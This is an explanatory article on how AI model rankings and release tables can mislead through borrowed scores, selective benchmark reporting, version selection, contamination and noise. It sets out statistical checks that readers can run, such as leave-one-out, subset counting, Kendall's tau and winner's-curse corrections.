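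Borrowed scores cause a different problem because the two numbers may come from different set-ups, as in the comparison of GPT-5 with Opus 4.1. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organisations had published a score for the same model on the same benchmark. In 94 of them (52%), the scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. Some of these differences may be errors in the database, which can mix up models or benchmarks with similar names. But many leads in release tables are much smaller than 5 points, so using a borrowed score can easily change which model comes first.

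Readers often can't find out why two scores differ, because the settings are missing. The database has results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers looked for basic settings such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The developers' records contained none of these settings, while the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of them.

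The contrast may make labs look worse than they are. OpenAI, for example, explained its 23 omitted tasks in footnotes, which an automatic collection can miss. Evaluators also can't control some settings. Desai and colleagues point out that several reasoning models, including GPT-5, accept only the default temperature.

### One release table and three rivals

How impressive a release looks can depend on which rival it is compared with. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 and published results on 35 benchmarks. The Substack writer scaling01 counted how often Kimi K3 beat three American models on those tests in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The last column below gives the models' mid-2026 scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Kimi K3 scored 57.

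| Rival | Tests on which Kimi K3 did better | Share | Rival's score on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 of 35 | 86% | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 35 | 54% | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 of 35 | 34% | 60 |

If Moonshot had compared Kimi K3 only with Opus 4.8, readers would have seen an open-weight model winning on almost every test. Moonshot also published the comparison with Fable 5, which showed that a stronger model existed. It could have hidden this by choosing its tests differently. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests. If Moonshot had dropped 12 of the others, Kimi K3 would have led on a majority of those left (12 of 23).

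Even so, Kimi K3 looks somewhat better on Moonshot's tests than on the independent index. It beats GPT-5.6 Sol on most of the tests but is two points behind it on the index. It beats Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but leads it by only one point on the index.

These win counts don't prove that Moonshot picked favourable tests. They don't measure the size of the gaps, and chance could explain the result against GPT-5.6 Sol, since a model has about a 37% chance of winning at least 19 of 35 independent tests against an equally good one. The 30 wins over Opus 4.8 are far too many to be chance, but Moonshot's tests may cover different skills from the index, or Kimi K3 may have run with a more favourable set-up.

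### Choosing among versions of a model

A lab can also keep the test fixed and choose among versions of its model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

A lab that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result benefits from luck as well as from real differences between the versions. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest rating among them would on average be about two standard errors too high, or about 10 rating points if the standard error is 5. Readers can't see this from a release table, because it lists only the version the lab selected.

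### Putting different tests on one scale

Researchers need to compare results from different sets of tests to find out whether labs favour tests that flatter their models. Plain averages are unsuitable because one set may be harder than another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this with stitching, the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the study and is one of the labs whose reporting it examines.

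The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

**score = σ(α(C − D))**

- **C** is the model's capability.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- **α** is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to hard.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

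When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged. It has no natural unit either, because doubling every C and D and halving every α also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting D = 0 and α = 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, has an estimated capability of 2.65. Its predicted score on WinoGrande is σ(2.65) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²·⁶⁵) ≈ 93%. GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, has a predicted score of 83%. On an invented harder test with D = 2.65 and the same slope, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 26%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on the easy test and 24 on the hard one. The second gap would affect a plain average more than twice as much as the first, whereas under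 stitching both correspond to the same difference in capability.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so more than 80% were missing. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then searched for the values of C, D and α that brought the predictions closest to the actual scores. Two models can be compared without sharing a test, as long as other models connect them. If model A took tests 1 and 2 and model B took tests 3 and 4, the scores of models that took all four show how much harder one pair is than the other.

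One capability number per model describes the data fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, predictions based on it explained 71% of the variation on average. But a lab could still make its models look better by choosing tests where they beat the predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern.

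Stitching can correct for the difficulty of a missing test, but not for a model's particular weakness on it. If a lab withholds a score because its model is bad at that kind of task, and nobody else runs the test on that model, the estimate of C will be too high. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

GeoBench also provides a small piece of evidence against deliberate selection. According to the study's list, none of the eight labs it checked had published a GeoBench score, not even Google DeepMind, whose models did unusually well on it.

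### Testing reported against unreported benchmarks

Ho and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the set of benchmarks. With all the data, the capability of the best models rises by about 0.55 units a year. They then refitted their statistical model 100 times, each time dropping a random part of the benchmarks. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.64.

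The estimated speed of progress therefore doesn't depend on a few particular tests. This is less reassuring for comparisons between rivals, because the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress, and because labs don't omit tests at random.

A second check addresses the labs' choices more directly by comparing the benchmarks that labs report with those they don't. Ho and colleagues call a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) had publicly reported a score on it. By this definition, 26 of the 41 benchmarks on their list were optimized-for.

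The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so Ho and colleagues used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. They compared the nine reported ones, including SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, with the ten unreported ones that had scores for the most models. If labs pick tests that flatter their models, or train their models for the tests they report, the models should look more capable on the nine reported benchmarks than on the ten unreported ones.

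Fitting the two groups separately produces two scales, which need a common reference point. Ho and colleagues used each benchmark in turn as this anchor, adding it to both groups. Averaged over all the anchors, the models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. At 0.55 units a year, that is about two and a half months of progress. (The paper calls it a sixth of a year, but by its own trend it is more than a fifth.)

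The researchers also split the benchmarks into two equal groups at random, 100 times for each anchor, to see whether chance could produce such a difference. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor and averaged 0.22. All of these values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the study found no statistically significant evidence that labs optimise for the tests they report or report them selectively.

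But the test was too weak to rule this out. With so few benchmarks, random splits often produce sizeable differences. If a difference of 0.12 units has a p-value of around 0.22, a difference would probably have to reach 0.2 or 0.25 units to be significant. The test could therefore miss an advantage equal to four or five months of progress.

The definition of "optimized-for" is also very broad. If Anthropic reports a benchmark once, it counts as reported for Google's and DeepSeek's models too. A lab may leave out a test on which its new model does badly, but the test stays in the reported group if rivals report it. If an independent evaluator has run the test on the new model, the bad result lowers that model's estimated capability on reported benchmarks, which would shrink the measured difference.

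Pooling all the labs can hide large differences between them. An average gain of 0.12 units could come from every model gaining 0.12, which would leave their order unchanged, or from a quarter of the models gaining 0.48 and the rest gaining nothing. The second case would affect rankings a great deal, since GPT-5's lead over OpenAI's earlier o3 was only 0.14 units.

Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret. Six of the nine reported benchmarks test coding, cybersecurity or mathematics, while the unreported ones on the full list include games and visual puzzles. Labs may put more effort into coding because customers pay for it, so their models may really be better at it. A better test would compare each lab's independently measured scores on the benchmarks it reports with its scores, also independently measured, on those that only its rivals report.

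### Old and new exam problems

Comparing a model's scores on two editions of the same exam avoids comparing unlike tests. AIME has 30 new problems each year, and human contestants did slightly better in 2025 than in 2024. A model whose skill extends to new problems should therefore score about the same on both, while a model that has learned the 2024 problems, or become used to very similar ones, should do worse on the 2025 edition.

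In 19 pairs of scores from Artificial Analysis's test set-up, the seven Chinese entries fell by an average of 13.7 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and the 12 Western entries by 4.5. The difference remains among the eight models that scored at least 80% on the 2024 edition, so a gap in strength between the two groups doesn't fully explain it.

| Model | Developer's country | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change |
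|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 80k | China | 84.7 | 61.0 | −23.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 | China | 89.3 | 76.0 | −13.3 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | China | 84.0 | 82.0 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | US | 82.3 | 73.3 | −9.0 |
| o4-mini (high) | US | 94.0 | 90.7 | −3.3 |
| o3 | US | 90.3 | 88.3 | −2.0 |
| Grok 4 | US | 94.3 | 92.7 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 88.7 | 87.7 | −1.0 |

In this group, the Chinese models lost 13.0 points on average and the American ones 3.4.

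The statistical evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. A t-test on all 19 changes in points gives a p-value of about 0.01, but the same test on percentage falls gives about 0.1. Much of the difference between the p-values comes from GPT-4o, whose drop from 15 to 6 is only 9 points but 60% of its score. Both tests also assume that the entries are independent, although three of the seven Chinese entries are DeepSeek models and two are for Kimi K2. The two Kimi K2 entries had almost identical scores on the 2024 edition, but one fell by 12.3 points and the other by 20.1.

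Other evaluators' results show a smaller contrast. Chinese models lost 21% of their 2024 score and Western models 10% in the 19 entries above, compared with 19.4% and 15.6% in scores from the research group GAIR, and 11.2% and 10.8% in Vals AI's results. GAIR's and Vals AI's results cover different and often weaker models, so they don't refute the larger contrast, but they make it less certain.

This design can separate general skill at competition mathematics from an advantage on the older problems, but it can't show what caused that advantage. A lab may have trained its model on the 2024 problems or on many similar ones, or the model may be less able to apply what it learned to new problems. The mix of topics may also have changed between the two years in a way that suited some models better. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the difference between the two groups' average drops in score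 amounts to fewer than three problems.

A small drop doesn't prove that the training data was clean either. The 2025 problems became public in February of that year, and several of the models came out months later. A model trained on both editions could score well on both.

The exam results are compatible with the test by Ho and colleagues, because AIME scores can reveal an advantage on older problems but not which results a lab withheld. If some labs' models gain a lot from familiar tests and others gain little, an average over all labs could still be as low as 0.12 units.

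Grouping models by country can hide the same kind of variation. Qwen3 lost the same number of points as OpenAI's o3, while MiniMax-M1 lost almost 12 times as many. Someone choosing between those two Chinese models would learn more from their individual rows in the table than from the national average.

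## Checks a reader can run on an averaged comparison

Outsiders rarely see the scores that labs withhold, but they can usually tell from a published table how much an average depends on its tests. They can work out how much each test contributes to a lead, then remove tests and see whether the ranking changes. The invented six-test table, in which model B leads model A by 1.5 points, can serve as an example.

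### Contributions and the leave-one-out check

Each test adds its gap times its weight, here one sixth, to the average gap. The last column below shows the average gap with one test left out.

| Invented test | Gap (A − B) | Contribution to the average gap | Average gap without this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered 1 | −1 | −0.17 | −1.6 (B leads) |
| Nearly mastered 2 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.8 (B leads) |
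| Hard 1 | +7 | +1.17 | −3.2 (B leads) |
| Hard 2 | +4 | +0.67 | −2.6 (B leads) |
| Language 1 | −10 | −1.67 | +0.2 (A leads) |
| Language 2 | −9 | −1.50 | 0.0 (tie) |
| All six | −9 | −1.50 | |

B's lead comes almost entirely from the two language tests. Without the first, A leads by 0.2 points, and without the second, the models tie. Removing any one of the other four tests leaves B ahead.

In a long table, a reader can compare gaps instead of recomputing the averages without each test. Removing a test reverses the order only if the leader's gap on that test is larger than its total lead across all the tests. B's total lead is 9 points, so removing Language 1, where B leads by 10, puts A ahead, and removing Language 2, where B leads by 9, produces a tie. Likewise, adding a seventh test would put A ahead if A beat B on it by more than 9 points.

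Removing one test at a time can miss the effect of a group of related tests, as DeepSeek's release table for V3 shows. DeepSeek-V3 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a total of 29.1 points over nine English and three Chinese tests. Its largest lead on a single test is 13.5 points, on Chinese SimpleQA, so removing any one test can't change which model is ahead. DeepSeek-V3 still leads by an average of 1.4 points without Chinese SimpleQA, but its average lead falls to 0.03 points without any of the three Chinese tests.

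It therefore makes sense to remove tests in groups, by language or subject, as well as one at a time. The reader should choose the groups before recalculating the averages, because if they try enough groupings, one will probably reverse a close result.

### Counting the subsets

A more thorough check is to compare the averages on every subset of a given size. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six invented tests. B leads in 10 of them, A leads in 4, and the two tie in 1.

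Knowing which subsets B doesn't lead in is more useful than knowing how many there are. The five are exactly those that keep both hard tests and leave out at least one language test. The count doesn't mean that B has a two-thirds chance of being the better model, because the subsets share most of their tests and are not random samples of all the tests that might matter.

These results show that B has the higher average on these six tests and that its lead depends on the language tests. Whether B is the better model overall, and whether the table is unfair to A, depends on the intended use, so the results alone can't establish either.

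A reader can also search for the smallest removal that changes the leader. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, did this with the votes behind Chatbot Arena. Dropping 0.003% of them, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change the top model. The ranking from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, was more robust. Like Oh's stability test, this is a search for the worst case, so it doesn't show how likely the order is to change by chance.

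### Kendall's tau

With more than two models, several pairs can change order at once. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. If neither ranking has ties, it is

**τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs**

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs that changed order is (1 − τ)/2. Since n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each pair that changes order lowers tau much more when the table has few models.

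| Models | Pairs | Tau if one pair changes order | Tau if two pairs change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| 13 | 78 | 0.974 | 0.949 |

A tau of 0.8 therefore means that one pair changed order among five models, but about eight pairs did among 13. A swap at the top of the table also lowers tau by as much as one at the bottom, although most readers care far more about the top.

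### Two papers that test their own rankings

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 models on 800 financial tasks that require software tools, for example to look up a company's balance sheet. A model's overall score is the plain average of nine metrics. A program computes three of them, and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rates the other six from 1 to 5. The nine metrics belong to one benchmark, but the same checks work on an average of several benchmarks.

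The researchers removed each of the nine metrics in turn. Five removals left the order of all 13 models unchanged, and the other four each swapped one pair, for a tau of 0.974. Giving the computed and the judged metrics equal total weight, which raised each computed metric from 11.1% of the score to 16.7%, swapped only the models in eighth and ninth place. In a separate test, replacing the average with the median swapped only the same two models.

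A reader can also use the published scores to check whether the scaling of ratings affects the ranking. Cao and colleagues divide each rating by 5 to get a score, so the worst possible rating still earns 0.2, and the judged metrics have a narrower possible range than the computed ones. Rescaling the ratings so that 1 counts as 0 and 5 counts as 1 lowers every model's score but leaves all 13 in the same order.

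Second place is less secure, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads third-placed GPT-5.4 by only 0.013. No single metric accounts for the whole lead, but removing two related ones (logical progression and progress score) would put GPT-5.4 ahead. The two models also swapped places when Cao and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Tau was still 0.949, because they were one of only two pairs, out of 78, that changed order.

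Sonnet 4.6 rated its own work in the original ranking. Cao and colleagues found no sign that judges favour models from their own family, but their evidence is that a DeepSeek model didn't rise under the DeepSeek judge, which doesn't settle whether a Claude judge favours Claude models. A lead of 0.013 could also reverse without any favouritism.

*DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) ranked seven models by their ability to build interactive data dashboards, with dashboards made by people as an eighth entry. An AI judge picks the better of two dashboards, and a statistical model estimates each entry's strength from its wins and losses. The tasks fall into 14 topics. Removing any one topic changed the order of at most two of the 28 pairs of entries (Kendall's tau with the full ranking was at least 0.857). Giving every topic equal weight swapped only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose estimated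 strengths were already too close to separate.

A topic contains about 7% of the tasks on average, so removing one is a mild test. Wang and Deng also ran a harsher test, ranking the entries on random samples of the leaderboard's 120 tasks. The average tau was 0.810 with 25 tasks, 0.867 with 50 and 0.945 with 100.

GPT-5.5 came first in all 300 samples of 100 tasks, even though its confidence interval overlaps that of the human dashboards. This can happen because any two samples of 100 from the same 120 tasks share most of their tasks. A plain average varies less than half as much across such samples as it would across new sets of 120 tasks.

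*Safety-Flag* (2026) applies the leave-one-out check to whole benchmarks. It ranks five content-moderation models on seven benchmarks, then recomputes the rankings with one benchmark left out at a time. In a separate test with 50 items per benchmark instead of 200, the ranking by F1 (a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases) stayed the same in 92% of draws. The ranking by calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, was less stable. Showing that a ranking is stable under one scoring rule therefore doesn't show that it is stable under another, even when both use the same answers.

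*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how much models differ and how far their performance depends on the benchmark. These estimates changed more when an informative benchmark was removed than when a model was removed, even one of the nine models, out of 54, that had results on every benchmark. A reader with limited time therefore has reason to check the list of benchmarks before the list of models.

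### Separating skew from noise

These checks mainly detect skew, which occurs when a model's lead depends on which tests are included in the average and how they are weighted. A lead can also be due to noise, in which case a new set of similar questions could easily reverse it. Adding questions to each test reduces noise but not skew.

The invented table can have both problems. If each of the six tests has 500 questions and the two models' results are independent, the standard error of B's 1.5-point lead is about 1.0 point. The 95% interval then runs from B being about 0.5 points behind to 3.5 points ahead, which is too wide to name a winner.

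B's leads on the two language tests are much more certain, at about 4.2 and 3.5 standard errors. A's average lead on the hard tests is about 2.5 standard errors. The models therefore probably have different strengths, even though their averages are too close to tell apart.

The noise in an average often comes mainly from its smallest test. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, show this for averages that give G benchmarks equal weight:

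**noise variance of the average = (1/G²) × (v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂ + … )**

Here v is the variance of a model's score on a single question, and n is the number of questions on the benchmark. If v is the same, a benchmark with a tenth as many questions adds ten times as much variance to the average. In one two-test average, GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, accounted for about 91% of the variance, and MMLU, with 14,042 questions, accounted for the other 9%.

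If Hard 2 in the invented table had 100 questions instead of 500, the standard error of B's lead would rise from 1.0 point to 1.4, and about two thirds of the variance would come from Hard 2 alone. A reader who can look up the size of only one test should look up the smallest test's.

Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to be statistically supported, and the median gap was only 0.17 standard errors. These figures don't account for providers that privately test several versions and submit the best.

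The calculation assumes that questions are independent draws. When the researchers drew whole MMLU subjects instead of individual questions, the correlation between the overall scores of closely related models rose from 0.46 to 0.92. The 91% share therefore depends on how chance is modelled.

### Luck at the top of the table

Noise also inflates the leader's score. Xu and colleagues estimated this inflation for 14 benchmarks. For each random draw of tasks from a benchmark, they recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its own score on the full benchmark, then scaled the average excess to the benchmark's real size. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and were larger than 1 point on seven benchmarks. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points.

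| Benchmark | Tasks | Leader's score | Corrected score | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 of 14 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 of 63 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 of 7 |

To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score on the first half was 2.38 points too high on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.73 points.

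A reader who subtracts a correction from the leader's score should also subtract one from the scores just below it, because those models were probably lucky too. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction is 0.90 points for the two leaders and 0.60 for the third-place entry, so their lead over it shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1 but doesn't reverse.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines how often the listed winner is truly the best model. It uses simulated data because the true order must be known. In simulations modelled on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the listed winner was truly best between 0% and 58% of the time when the questions were redrawn. The paper proposes publishing a set of plausible winners instead of one name. At 95% confidence, these sets contained 8 to 35 models.

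Many of these models are nearly equal, so the finding casts more doubt on headlines about which model leads than on using a leaderboard to make a shortlist.

### Looking beyond the table

A reader can look for tests that a lab left out of a release table by comparing it with the lab's last two or three tables and listing the benchmarks that have disappeared. Calculations on the current table alone can't recover the missing tests. Some will have been dropped for an obvious reason, such as saturation or known faults. For the rest, a rival's table or an independent evaluator may have a score, and the database that Reuel and colleagues built is one place to look. If no score exists, the reader can still use the shortcut from the leave-one-out check to find the gap needed to change the order.

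A reader can also compare the scores a lab did publish with an independent evaluator's, but a disagreement doesn't prove that the lab picked favorable tests, because test settings also affect results. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compared 12 models under 26 combinations of ordinary test settings, such as original or shuffled order. Four of the models came first under at least one combination, though the questions stayed the same.

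Two of the four models took first place in 24 of the 26 combinations, with median leads of about 5 and 3 percentage points. The other two won once each, by one and three questions out of 3,679. When two evaluators disagree, a reader should therefore compare their settings before suspecting their choice of benchmarks. If both have run the same benchmark and get similar scores, a difference between their overall rankings probably comes from the other benchmarks or from how the benchmarks are weighted.

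Readers can also check whether the tests were chosen before anyone saw the results. Six tests can form 63 different averages, counting single tests, and model A leads in 18 of them. A developer who computes them all can easily pick a favourable one. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks evaluators to specify what they are measuring before they run anything and to explain their choice of tasks. The network's members are government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The checklist by Reuel and colleagues goes further and asks whether there is a public, verifiable plan with criteria for selecting and excluding tasks.

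Scientists call such a plan a preregistration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because it becomes easy to try many versions and report one. This answers the objection that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can run it again. The argument seems even stronger for averages, because choosing different tests from existing results costs nothing. The paper accepts that dishonest researchers can still lie, but argues that a dated record makes deception riskier.

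A missing preregistration isn't a sign of bad faith, however. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues don't require one, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Readers can often use weaker evidence that the benchmark list was fixed in advance, such as a methodology page with a version number, or an earlier release that used the same list. Even such a list can favour the lab that chose it, because a lab usually knows from development which kinds of task suit its model.

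### Stable rankings on the wrong tests

All the statistical checks treat the available tests or questions as a sample from a larger population, and their results depend on what that population is. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. But that analysis supports conclusions only about those questions, subjects and prompts.

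When Neuhof and Benjamini treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the models' ranges of plausible ranks overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. Treating the prompts as the sample made much less difference. They conclude that rankings vary more between subjects than between prompt wordings. On virology, for example, nearly all the models were equivalent.

Researchers build benchmarks where questions are easy to find and answers are easy to grade, and publishers then choose among the results, so the published benchmarks are not a random sample of the tasks that people want done. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards tasks that a machine can score. An uncertainty interval calculated from such benchmarks accounts for chance in the choice of similar benchmarks, but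 not for the kinds of work that no benchmark includes.

A ranking can pass every check and still mislead. If the same model scores highest on ten English exam benchmarks, removing some of them can't change the leader. But a company that needs a model to answer customers' calls in Hindi still wouldn't know which one to choose, because none of the benchmarks test that.

That company would learn more by testing the three or four best candidates on some of its own calls. A small trial is noisy, since a score of 70% on 50 calls has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. It could still expose a large weakness, and the company could add more calls if the best two candidates had similar scores.
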